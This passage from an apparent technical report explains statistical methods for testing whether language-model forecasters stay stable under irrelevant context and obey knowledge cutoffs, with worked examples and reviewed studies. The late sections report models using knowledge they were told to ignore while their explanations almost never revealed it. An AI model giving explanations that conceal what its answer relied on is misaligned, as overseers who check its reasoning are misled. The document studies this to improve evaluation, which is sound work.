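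A bootstrap handles this automatically. The tester draws 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, keeps all the answers to each one, and recalculates the average shift. The tester repeats this 1,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the 95% confidence interval.

Testing many remarks also makes false alarms likely. If 20 remarks have no effect and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one result is significant at the 5% level is 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Yang and colleagues applied it in groups of 12 tests, which lowered the threshold to about 0.4%. Only 5 of their 120 comparisons with paraphrases remained significant. A claim that a model is stable under all 20 remarks needs no such correction, because the model must pass all 20 equivalence tests.

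### A worked example

Suppose a tester asks one question 20 times without a remark and 20 times with it. The mean forecast is 0.31 without the remark and 0.34 with it, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each case. The tester chose an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points.

The estimated shift is 0.03. Its standard error is 0.05 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 0.016. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from about −0.001 to 0.061. It includes zero, so the test doesn't show a shift. The 90% interval, from 0.004 to 0.056, extends beyond 0.02, so the test doesn't show equivalence either. The tester has too few draws to reach either conclusion.

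Twenty draws could not have shown equivalence here. The 90% interval extends 2.6 points on each side, which is more than the 2-point margin, so the test would have failed even if the two means had been identical. If the true shift is zero, the tester needs about 107 draws per context for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

Other results would have allowed a conclusion. In this table all figures are in percentage points and the margin is still 2:

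| Estimated shift | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.6 | −0.1 to 6.1 | 0.4 to 5.6 | Undecided |
| 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 to 4.0 | 2.2 to 3.8 | A shift, too large to ignore |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 to 1.4 | 0.3 to 1.3 | A shift, but a negligible one |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.8 to 1.2 | −0.6 to 1.0 | No shift detected, and equivalent |

Sampling noise inflates the average size of the shifts across many questions when their direction is ignored. If the remark has no effect on any question, the estimated shifts from 20 draws per context still scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Their average is close to zero when positive and negative shifts can cancel, but their average absolute size is about 1.3 points, because the average size of a normally distributed error is about 0.8 times its standard deviation. With a single draw per context,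 the average absolute size would be 5.6 points.

de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, used a measure of this type. They reworded 19 science problems in several ways and scored each solution by its similarity to a reference solution. For the steadiest of seven models, the score changed by 0.049 on average, ignoring direction. They also repeated the original problems unchanged to measure sampling noise, but their formula for the average doesn't subtract it, so some of the 0.049 may be noise.

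One way to correct for noise is to square the estimated shifts, average the squares, and subtract the squared standard error. Another is to apply the same calculation to two batches of answers to the unchanged prompt and see how large a shift noise alone produces.

### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers also often want to test a program without knowing the correct output. In 1998, T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed checking how the program's outputs relate to each other. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) illustrates this with a program that squares numbers. An engineer who doesn't know the square of 7,318 still knows that −7,318 must have the same square. If the program gives two different results, at least one is wrong.

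An invariance test is a form of metamorphic testing, which typically transforms an input, runs the system on both versions, and checks whether the outputs have an expected relationship, called a metamorphic relation. In an invariance test, the transformation adds an irrelevant remark, and the relation is that the forecast stays the same. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reviewed 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing with language models in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*.

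The method can raise false alarms, because a transformation may change more than the tester intended. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 560,000 tests on three models with 36 relations. The models violated the relations 18% of the time on average, with rates between 0% and 80% for individual relations. The researchers examined more than 900 violations by hand (the paper gives both 937 and 967) and judged about 62% of them to be real faults. They sampled evenly from each combination of model, task and relation, so the 62% doesn't apply directly to all the violations.

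The most common cause of false alarms was the transformation itself. One, for example, added a spelling mistake that changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?" In other cases, the software failed to recognise that two different answers were acceptable, such as "son" and "successor" for the relation between Charles I and Charles II. Forecasters' answers are numbers, so they are easy to compare, but faulty transformations can still cause false alarms.

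It may be even harder to tell which edits should leave a forecast unchanged, because small changes in meaning can change a probability. Zheng and colleagues say, for example, that replacing "good" with "excellent" in a film review shouldn't change its classification as positive. That is reasonable when the only labels are positive, neutral and negative. But if the model gives the probability that the reviewer will recommend the film, the replacement should raise it.

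Random variation explains only some of the violations. Cho and colleagues reran each of the 99,099 failed tests nine times. Counting the original failure, 62% of them failed in at least six of the ten runs, and 28% failed in all ten. Consistency is also weak evidence of accuracy, since in about 27% of all the study's tests, the relation held even though the model's answer to the original input was wrong.

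### JevBench

Feng (2026), in *JevBench*, applied metamorphic testing to probabilities. The benchmark covers small, specialised models that read a text and give probabilities for answers to set questions about it, such as whether a customer is asking for a refund. It has 50 relations in five groups:

- different descriptions of the same question should receive the same answer
- an answer shouldn't depend on which other questions are in the same request
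- probabilities should add up correctly
- a claim shouldn't be more probable than another claim that follows from it
- adding or removing an irrelevant option shouldn't change the relative probabilities of the others

The full benchmark has 240 invented cases and 12,000 tests, but the reported scores come from a fixed subset of 1,200. A model passes a test if its probabilities are within 0.05 of satisfying the required relationship. Its overall score is its average pass rate across the five groups. The 21 models scored between 56.5 and 83.9 out of 100, and Feng calculated confidence intervals by resampling the cases.

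The tests involving other questions in the same request come closest to testing irrelevant context. Nineteen models passed all of them, and the other two failed because of their design. One processes all the questions as a single text, so each answer can depend on the questions before it. The other includes the full list of questions in the prompt for each question. When Feng reversed the order of the questions, the first model's answers stayed within the tolerance in only 13% of tests, and the second's in only 4%. In the second model's worst case, reordering moved more than 0.9 of the probability between answers.

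Every model did worst on tests of whether its probabilities added up correctly. Feng negated some questions by putting a fixed phrase in front of them, such as one asking whether "yes" would be a false answer. The probabilities of "yes" for the original and negated questions should sum to 1, but they did so, within the tolerance, in only 7% of these tests. In 87% of the failures, both probabilities were above one half or both were below it, as if the negation had no effect. When the negation was worded more naturally, 42% of tests passed.

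Feng also scored an artificial model that ignores its input and gives every possible answer the same probability. It scored 89.4, higher than all the real models, although its answers were no better than guessing. It passed every test in four of the groups and failed only some of the tests of whether probabilities add up correctly. A high score for stability or coherence is therefore worth little unless the forecasts are also accurate.

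Feng didn't test general-purpose language models, and the questions were about the content of a text, not future events. The scoring would also need to change for models that sample their answers. The models Feng ran always gave the same answer to the same prompt, so one answer per prompt was enough. If a model's answers have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, two answers to the same prompt would differ by more than 5 points about 48% of the time, so even a perfectly invariant model would fail about half of the tests that require answers to match within 5 points.

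### Consistency checks for forecasters

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied the same idea to real forecasting questions. They took questions from forecasting sites and generated others from news articles, then used a language model to write logically related questions. The forecasting models answered each question separately. The researchers defined ten checks, including these:

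| Check | Questions | What the forecasts should satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | P, and P in other words | They are equal |
| Negation | P, and not P | They sum to 1 |
| Consequence | P, and Q, which must be true if P is | Q is at least as probable as P |
| Conditional | P, Q if P happens, and both P and Q | The first two multiply to give the third |

Paleka and colleagues compare violations of different checks by calculating the profit each would guarantee a bettor. They treat each forecast as a price that the bettor can move. If the bettor moves the price of an event from p to r, the reward is log(r/p) if the event happens and log((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. Suppose a model gives 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation. The bettor moves these to about 0.45 and 0.55, which sum to 1. If the event happens, the bettor loses 0.106 on the first price and gains 0.117 on the second.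 If it doesn't, the bettor gains 0.096 on the first and loses 0.086 on the second. The profit is about 0.01 either way, and the researchers count any profit of 0.01 or more as a failed check.

For two forecasts p and q of the same event, the same reasoning gives a guaranteed profit of

−2 log(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)))

This is zero when p equals q. It could also measure context shift, with p as the forecast without a remark and q as the forecast with it. Like log-odds, it gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. Changes from 50% to 40% and from 1% to 4% both produce a profit of just over 0.01. Unlike log-odds, it stays finite when just one of the two forecasts is 0% or 100%.

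The researchers used a second measure, based on sampling. A hypothetical forecaster simulates the future many times and reports how often each event occurs. The measure is how far the model's forecasts are from what this forecaster could produce by chance.

The models, all from 2024, often failed. By the betting measure, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 56% of the paraphrase checks on questions from forecasting sites and 53% on questions from news articles. It failed 58% and 52% of the negation checks on the same two sets. Not all of these failures come from the wording, because sampling noise can push a pair of answers past the threshold, and some paraphrases may have changed the question. Asking the same question twice in identical words would show how often noise alone causes a failure.

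Models with more violations tended to have worse Brier scores, but the pattern varied by check and by question source. For paraphrases, the correlation between violations and Brier scores was 0.57 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.13 on news questions. For negation, it was 0.60 on questions from forecasting sites and −0.36 on news questions. Paleka and colleagues note that some of the overall pattern arises because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate. When they adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to be more consistent on particular checks, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

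### Why coherence and invariance are different demands

A model can be coherent in each context and still give different forecasts in the two. It can also be incoherent in exactly the same way every time. Here are two invented models that forecast whether a stock will rise:

| Model and context | Rise | No rise | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, no remark | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Model A, battery remark | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
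| Model B, no remark | 0.62 | 0.45 | 1.07 |
| Model B, battery remark | 0.62 | 0.45 | 1.07 |

Model A passes the negation check in both contexts, but its forecast changes by 10 points between them. Model B gives the same forecasts in both contexts but fails the negation check each time.

Good results on one property therefore can't replace tests of the other. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested whether the probabilities that models gave to different outcomes of the same event were logically consistent. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored 0.995 and 0.999 on two measures of this consistency, where 1 is perfect. Those scores don't measure whether an irrelevant remark would have changed the probabilities.

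Training can also make a model's forecasts more consistent in one way and less consistent in another. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) ran the checks of Paleka and colleagues on the model Qwen3-8B before and after training it to forecast. By the betting measure, the average violation fell from 0.030 to 0.020 for paraphrases but rose from 0.043 to 0.063 for negation.

Model A is arguably still incoherent, because a bettor could buy a ticket on a rise for 0.60 from the model without the remark, sell the same ticket for 0.70 to the model with it, and keep 0.10 whatever happened. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) similarly treats disagreement between paraphrases as a violation of a "law of one price". Andrews and Sarkar also use linear programming to look for guaranteed gains across a whole set of forecasts.

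The objection is right if the two forecasts belong to a single set of prices, which depends on the added text. If the text said that the company had just won a large order, forecasts of 0.60 without the news and 0.70 with it would be reasonable. A bettor could make the same guaranteed gain, but only because the forecasts were based on different information, as if they came from two people and only one had heard the news. Within one context, a tester can check that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1 without knowing whether the context is relevant, but must judge the added text irrelevant before calling a difference between contexts a fault.

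## Can a forecaster be well calibrated and still be moved by irrelevant context?

Yes, because calibration concerns averages over groups of events, and individual forecasts can change a great deal without affecting it. Suppose a model forecasts 100 events, and 50 of them happen. Without a stray remark in the prompt, it gives every event a probability of 50%. With the remark, it gives 80% to 50 of the events, 40 of which happen, and 20% to the other 50, 10 of which happen. The model is perfectly calibrated in both contexts, yet the remark moved every forecast by 30 percentage points.

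The Brier score does reflect this change, falling from 0.25 to 0.16. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives a starker example, in which it rains every other day. A forecaster who says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days and one who always says 50% are both calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25. The paper splits the Brier score into a calibration score and a refinement score. The calibration score is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the events given that probability happened. The refinement score measures how mixed the outcomes are among events that received the same forecast. In the example with the remark, the calibration score is zero in both contexts, so the whole improvement comes from refinement.

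Two contexts can even produce the same calibration and the same Brier score while the forecasts differ widely. Here are 400 invented events:

| Number of events | Forecast without remark | Forecast with remark | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 70% | 90 |
| 100 | 70% | 30% | 50 |
| 100 | 30% | 70% | 50 |
| 100 | 30% | 30% | 10 |

In each context, 140 of the 200 events given 70% happened, and so did 60 of the 200 given 30%. Both Brier scores are 0.21, but half of the forecasts moved by 40 points between contexts. When the events are grouped by both forecasts, half of the events happened in each group where the forecasts disagree, so neither 70% nor 30% was right there. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) proves more generally that if two models of the same data disagree substantially, their disagreement can be used to show that at least one is wrong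 and to improve it.

A forecaster can also be unmoved by irrelevant context but poorly calibrated. A model that always answers 90% is perfectly stable, but it is calibrated only if 90% of the events happen. If half of them do, its Brier score is 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. Small language models come close to always giving the same number when people ask how confident they are in their answers. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

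*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found a similar pattern in the words models use to describe how likely an event is. The models were generally consistent but poorly calibrated. Raising the temperature improved their calibration but made repeated answers less consistent. This trade-off depends partly on how the study defines calibration, since a model scores better when its wording changes with the underlying probabilities.

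### What a shift costs in accuracy

Let p be the forecast without the remark, y the outcome (1 or 0), and d the shift, so that the forecast with the remark is p + d. Its squared error is

(p + d − y)² = (p − y)² + 2d(p − y) + d²

Averaged over many questions, the remark therefore raises the expected Brier score by

E[d²] + 2E[d(p − y)]

The second term is zero under two assumptions. One is that the shift is uncorrelated with the error p − y, so the remark doesn't tend to correct forecasts that were too high or too low. The other is that either p is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero, or the shift averages zero. Instability then adds E[d²] to the expected Brier score. If every forecast moves by 5 percentage points, some up and some down, the increase is 0.05² = 0.0025, which would raise a Brier score of 0.20 to 0.2025.

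These assumptions can fail near the ends of the probability scale. A forecast of 2% can rise by 5 points but fall by only 2, so the remark may raise forecasts near zero on average even if it is equally likely to push them up or down.

If the shift is correlated with the error, it can worsen the score by more or less than E[d²], or even improve it. When the remark moved forecasts from 50% to 80% and 20%, E[d²] was 0.09, but the other term was −0.18, so the score improved by 0.09. Moving the same forecasts back to 50% would worsen the score by exactly 0.09. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) compares departures from a baseline forecast to a stake. The forecaster loses the square of each departure and gets something back only if the departures are correlated with the outcomes.

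Bias can also make an irrelevant remark look helpful. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Claude's forecasts for cancer trials were on average 9.6 points too low. If a cheerful remark had raised them all by 5 points, the Brier score would have improved by about 0.007 (2 × 0.05 × 0.096 − 0.0025), ignoring forecasts too close to 100% to rise that far. A gloomy remark that lowered them all by 5 points would have worsened it by about 0.012. Neither remark would have been evidence about any trial, so a better score doesn't show that the forecasts should have changed.

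### How many outcomes would reveal the shift?

Suppose a tester scores forecasts on the same questions with known outcomes, with and without the remark, and the remark moves each forecast up or down by 5 points at random. The squared error on one question changes by 2d(p − y) + d², where p is the forecast without the remark, d is the shift and y is the outcome (1 or 0). The average change is 0.0025. If the average squared error without the remark is 0.20, the variance of the change is 4 × 0.0025 × 0.20 = 0.002. The standard deviation is therefore 0.045, about 18 times the average change.

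The 95% confidence interval from n questions extends 1.96 × 0.045/√n on each side of the estimate. With about 1,200 resolved questions, this distance is 0.0025, the same size as the effect, so the interval would exclude zero only about half of the time. An 80% chance of detecting the effect requires about 2,500 questions.

| Shift, up or down | Rise in Brier score | Questions for the interval to just exclude zero | Questions for an 80% chance of detection |
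|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.0004 | 7,700 | 15,700 |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 1,200 | 2,500 |
| 10 points | 0.01 | 310 | 630 |
| 20 points | 0.04 | 77 | 160 |

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) uses the same reasoning to calculate how many questions a forecaster needs to answer to show that it beats a market price. If its forecasts typically differ from the price by 15 percentage points, a one-sided test needs 1,392 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a Brier score advantage of 0.01, and 5,567 to detect an advantage of 0.005.

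A base score of 0.20 is realistic. The 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested on stock returns scored between 0.197 and 0.216. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave models only the text of about 1,500 resolved Polymarket questions. The four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, each with a margin of error of about 0.01. With that margin, a tester who used different questions for the two contexts would need roughly 48,000 questions per context to detect a difference of 0.0025.

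Comparing models on the same questions narrows the margins of error, but they remain wide. The 95% interval for the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 ran from −0.011 to 0.004. That margin of about 0.0075 on each side is three times the score penalty from a 5-point shift.

Accuracy leaderboards are therefore a weak way to detect instability. A leaderboard that uses one fixed prompt for every question doesn't vary the context. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that adding questions doesn't reduce the uncertainty due to the choice of prompt. More questions only give a more precise estimate of how well the model does with that prompt.

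Forecasters with similar scores can also make different kinds of error. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B to forecast using five different reward formulas. On 965 new questions, the trained versions had Brier scores between 0.165 and 0.173, compared with 0.186 before training. The researchers estimated how much of each version's improvement came from less bias, better information and less noise, and found that the proportions differed even between versions with similar scores. These estimates depend on a statistical model of the forecasts. An irrelevant remark would add bias if it raised every forecast, and noise if it pushed forecasts in random directions.

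Benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong can hide even more instability, because gains and losses cancel out. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) found that adding made-up words to benchmark questions usually hardly changed average performance, but its measure of instability on individual questions reached 13.6%. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports the same pattern for paraphrased questions. Shifts in probability forecasts don't cancel in this way under the Brier score. Under the assumptions above, each shift worsens the score by d² whatever its direction, though this effect is tiny for small shifts.

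A tester can measure the shift directly by asking a model the same question repeatedly in each of two contexts. If the model's answers vary by 2 points, as was typical in the cancer study, asking five times in each context gives the difference between the means a standard error of 1.3 points, so a 5-point shift would be easy to detect. Learning how common such shifts are would take more questions, but the tester wouldn't need to know the outcome of any of them.

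Andrews and Sarkar's results show that a measure can be informative without using outcomes. Arbitrage profit differed about 100-fold across their 15 models and separated 101 of the 105 possible pairs at the 95% level, while the Brier score separated only 32. Arbitrage profit measures coherence, though, and a different measure might not separate models as well. Rankings by arbitrage profit and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91, so accuracy was still a useful guide to which models were more coherent.

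### When a small shift matters more

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Unlike the Brier score, it penalises errors more heavily near 0 and 100%. If the true probability is 50% and the forecast slips to 48%, the expected log score worsens by 0.0008. If the true probability is 3% and the forecast slips to 1%, it worsens by 0.013, about 16 times as much. The expected Brier score worsens by 0.0004 in both cases.

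Average Brier scores can also give little weight to skill at forecasting rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a hypothetical test in which half of the questions have a 50% base rate and half have a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but can only give the base rate for the 50% questions scores 0.125. One who can only give the base rate for the rare events, but improves their Brier score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15, scores about 0.10 and ranks higher, since lower scores are better.

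Small shifts also matter when someone acts on a forecast only above a certain level. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) show that each such decision defines its own scoring rule, based on what people lose by acting on the forecast. In the earlier flood insurance example, cover was worth buying when the risk was above 20%. Suppose the true risk is 18%, and stray remarks shift the forecast to 23% for half of the homeowners and to 13% for the other half. Those who get 13% rightly decline. Those who get 23% pay 200 dollars to avoid an expected loss of 180, so the shifts cost an average of 10 dollars per homeowner. If the true risks were instead spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the same shifts would lead only about 5% of homeowners to choose wrongly, and the average cost across all homeowners would be 1.25 dollars.

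*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) considers using a model's stated confidence to decide which of its answers a person should check. It found that asking for confidence in different but equivalent ways changed the stated confidence enough to change those decisions.

Comparing forecasts made in different contexts is risky too. Suppose a client asks about two builders in separate sessions, and their true chances of finishing on time are 60% and 64%. If each forecast independently moves up or down by 5 points, the client has a one in four chance of seeing 65% for the worse builder and 59% for the better one. If both forecasts move 5 points in the same direction, the 4-point gap remains.

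A shift that many users share doesn't harm such comparisons, but it distorts totals more than independent shifts do. Suppose an insurer adds up forecasts for 10,000 houses, each with an 18% flood risk, and expects 1,800 floods. If each forecast independently moves up or down by 5 points, the shifts mostly cancel, and the total is typically off by about 5 floods. But if a line in the provider's hidden text raises every forecast by 5 points, the total is off by 500.

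Using several models would help only if they reacted differently to the irrelevant context. Li and colleagues found that the squared errors of their six models had an average correlation of 0.62, and 0.75 among the Claude models. But squared errors would be correlated even if the models reacted to context in completely different ways, because a surprising outcome increases every sensible forecaster's error.

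## Do stated dates change forecasts?

Nearly every forecasting prompt contains a date, and whether changing it should change the forecast depends on what the date is there for:

| Role of the date | Example | Should changing it change the forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes the time left | "Today is 1 March. Will the minister resign by 31 December?" | Usually |
| Limits the knowledge the model may use | "Use only what was known before 1 January 2023." | Yes, if the excluded knowledge matters |
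| Incidental | Today's date in the hidden text above a question that doesn't depend on it | No |

### Informative and incidental dates

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the question date as the day someone asks a question and the resolution date as the day the outcome becomes known. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date when its training data end. In the paper's example, someone asks on 12 December 2023 whether SpaceX will launch a spacecraft and return it from orbit by June 2024. The forecast should be lower if the question date is closer to the deadline, as in the earlier example of a government that might fall.

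*Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) distinguishes unscheduled events like these, which can happen at many points in time, from events decided on a fixed date, such as elections. The time left can matter for scheduled events too. Suppose a candidate leads by 4 percentage points, and the lead drifts at random with a standard deviation of 0.5 points a day. Ignoring polling errors, the candidate has a 98% chance of winning with 16 days to go but only 69% with 256 days to go.

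Forecasts tend to become more accurate as the resolution date approaches. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* found this for both language models and market prices, and attributed it to the extra information that becomes available. This result doesn't show that the models used the date correctly, because the news changed as well.

A tester can keep the time left before a question resolves constant by moving every date in the question by the same amount. But the year may still be informative. A forecaster who remembers the financial crisis should expect weak growth if the date is November 2008. To make the year irrelevant, the tester also has to rule out such knowledge, usually by telling the model to ignore everything that happened after a certain date.

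Researchers often give this instruction when they backtest models, or test them on past events. *LEAF* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, prompts models for a probability "based strictly on intelligence available as of" a stated date. Backtests give quick results, but they are fair only if the model follows the instruction.

### The fake date tests

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, gave models the same economic figures under two different dates. The two researchers work at the Bank of Russia and wanted to know whether economists can trust backtests of language models. Here is one of their pairs of prompts:

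| Part of the prompt | True date | Fake date |
|---|---|---|
| Today's date | 15 May 2005 | 15 February 2030 |
| US interest rate | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Economic growth over the past year | 3.6% (first quarter of 2005) | 3.6% (last quarter of 2029) |
| Inflation over the past year | 3.5% (April 2005) | 3.5% (January 2030) |
| Date to forecast | 15 May 2006 | 15 February 2031 |
| Test I: ignore knowledge after | 15 May 2002 | 15 May 2002 |
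| Test II: ignore knowledge after | 15 May 2005 | 15 May 2005 |

The interest rate is the lower end of the range set by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

The tests are designed to detect two biases that can make backtests misleading. Lookahead bias is the use of information about what happened later. Context bias comes from having detailed information about the situation at the time, such as policy debates and officials' speeches. A model has this information for 2005 but will lack it for dates long after its training ended.

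Test I depends on two assumptions:

- **Obedience:** the model uses only the figures in the prompt and what it knows from before the cutoff.
- **Indifference to the date:** with the same figures and the same cutoff, the forecasts have the same distribution for any two dates far enough after the cutoff.

If obedience and indifference both hold, the true and fake dates must produce the same distribution of forecasts, so a difference shows that at least one doesn't hold. Eliseev and Seleznev assume indifference, so they interpret a difference as disobedience and a sign of lookahead bias. They set the cutoff three years before the true date so that detailed knowledge of the situation at the time wouldn't affect the result.

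Test II removes the three-year gap, as in an ordinary backtest. Failing it suggests context bias if the model passed test I, but could result from either bias if the model also failed test I.

Ignoring the stated date is only approximately correct. Someone who knew nothing about events after May 2002 could reasonably treat 2005 and 2030 differently, because the Federal Reserve is more likely to have changed its policies in 28 years than in three.

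Eliseev and Seleznev took figures from 80 quarterly dates between May 2005 and February 2025. Three open-weight models (Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1) forecast the interest rate, inflation and economic growth a year ahead. For each combination of model, variable and date, the researchers drew 100 forecasts with the true date and 100 with the fake one, at a temperature of 0.7.

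They compared each pair of distributions with a permutation test based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two distributions in the share of forecasts at or below any given value. For example, if 80% of the forecasts with the true date are at or below 1%, but only 30% of those with the fake date are, the gap at 1% is 0.5.

Every model failed both tests for all three variables. With 10,000 permutations, the smallest possible p-value for one date was 0.0001. The Bonferroni correction for 80 dates multiplies this by 80, giving 0.008, and every model had that corrected p-value for every variable in test I. However, one clearly different date out of 80 is enough for a model to fail.

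The size of the differences varied by date and model. They were largest around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the 2020 pandemic. For 2010 to 2012, forecasts of the interest rate were almost always close to zero with the true date but often higher with the fake date. To find out why the forecasts differed, Eliseev and Seleznev read a random sample of answers from test I for two dates:

| | November 2008 | May 2021 |
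|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 1% | 0% |
| Economic growth | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Inflation | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| Forecasts with the true date, compared with the fake date | Lower for all three variables | Higher for economic growth |

When the prompt stated the true date, November 2008, the models' explanations usually described the figures as the start of a recession. Kimi-K2's explanations often mentioned events after the 2005 cutoff, such as the Federal Reserve's rate cuts and stress in the financial system. DeepSeek's explanations didn't always mention real events and could look like ordinary economic reasoning, but with the same figures and a date in 2030, they gave rising inflation as the greater risk. For May 2021, the models' explanations identified a recovery from the pandemic. Qwen3's often named the pandemic as something the prompt did not allow it to consider.

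A forecaster who could use everything known in November 2008 should also have expected a recession. The models' mistake was using this knowledge when the prompt told them not to. The tests are therefore better evidence that models fail to follow instructions about which knowledge to use than that an incidental date changes their forecasts.

The sampled answers for these two dates rarely mentioned anything that happened after the true date. In a clearer example from Test II, Qwen3's explanation of its inflation forecast from August 2008 figures mentioned the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

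### What a failure proves

Eliseev and Seleznev say that a failure is a serious reason to doubt a backtest but doesn't prove lookahead bias. A model might follow the cutoff for 2005 but not for 2030, or draw on different parts of its permitted knowledge for the two dates. It might also react to particular numbers, such as years that often appear in science fiction. In test I, it might mistake the stated date for the cutoff. Passing wouldn't prove a model unbiased either, because later knowledge could affect both sets of forecasts in the same way.

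To test the effect of the stated date by itself, the researchers also moved the cutoff to 15 August 2025, close to the models' release, and varied the stated date up to 2035. The models could not have known about events on nearly all of these dates, so this test comes closer than the main ones to measuring the effect of an incidental date.

The check covered 45 combinations of three models, three variables and figures from five past dates. Small p-values were more common than expected if the stated date had no effect. When the researchers excluded stated dates before August 2028, ten combinations had a p-value of 0.001 or less in at least 10% of comparisons. Seven of these were for Qwen3, three for DeepSeek and none for Kimi-K2.

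In six of the ten cases, forecasts differed less between any two future dates than between the true date and 2030. Two others were seasonal, because Qwen3's growth forecasts depended on the month, and they dropped off the list when the researchers compared the same months. In the last two, both from Qwen3 with figures from February 2025, changing one future date to another changed the forecast about as much as replacing the true date with 2030. A date can therefore affect a forecast even when the model knows nothing about the period, but this effect was usually smaller than the effect of recognising a familiar period. Eliseev and Seleznev recommend repeating the check for every new prompt and model.

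All of these are point forecasts, such as an interest rate of 5.0%, not event probabilities. The spread of 100 answers shows sampling noise, not the uncertainty the model would report. A model that predicts a lower rate when the date changes would probably also give a higher probability of a rate cut, but the experiment didn't collect probabilities.

### Can a model pretend not to know?

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested three models that were instructed to answer as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. The instruction produced the expected change of answer about 82.5% of the time for questions directly about something that had changed since then, such as who was US president. It did so 19.2% of the time when later events affected the answer only indirectly, as with the year of the Tokyo Olympics. A model with a pretended cutoff in 2018 should answer 2020, because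 the pandemic that delayed the Games to 2021 came after the cutoff.

Models that reason at length before answering did better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about half the time. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports that prompts based on recall also improved compliance, most of all on indirect questions.

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the instruction on probability forecasts. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. For 201 questions, the outcome was known before any of the models' training data ended, so the models had probably seen it. The other 276 resolved after all of the models' training cutoffs. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, which was before any of the questions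 resolved.

If the models obeyed, they should have done about equally well on both sets. The researchers therefore measured the gap between pretended and real ignorance:

gap = mean Brier score on the 276 questions − mean Brier score on the 201 questions

Both scores come from prompts with the instruction. A positive gap means the models did better on the outcomes they were supposed to ignore.

The study's headline figure is a "52% performance gap". This is neither 52 percentage points nor a 52% difference in accuracy. It is the share of the original difference that remained after the instruction, as these invented scores show:

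| Questions | Instruction to ignore later knowledge | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes before the cutoffs | No | 0.100 |
| Outcomes before the cutoffs | Yes | 0.148 |
| Outcomes after the cutoffs | Yes | 0.200 |

The difference between the first and last rows is 0.100. The instruction removes 0.048 of it, or 48%, and leaves 0.052, or 52%.

When the prompt asked for a forecast directly, the real gap averaged 0.086 for the three reasoning models and 0.064 for the other six. These gaps are large for forecasting, where good models often differ by about 0.01. However, the study's numbers are not all consistent, as one of its tables gives average scores of 0.11 and 0.24, a gap of 0.13.

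The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little further difference. Nearly 99% of the reasoning models' explanations contained no explicit reference to later knowledge, yet these models had the larger gap. Reading a model's explanation is therefore a poor way to check whether it followed the instruction.

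### How much of the gap is remembered outcomes?

The 276 later questions were about as difficult for people as the earlier ones. Their early forecasts on Metaculus had Brier scores of 0.243 on the later questions and 0.232 on the earlier ones. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September, scored 0.204. The two models had similar scores on questions that neither model's training data could have covered.

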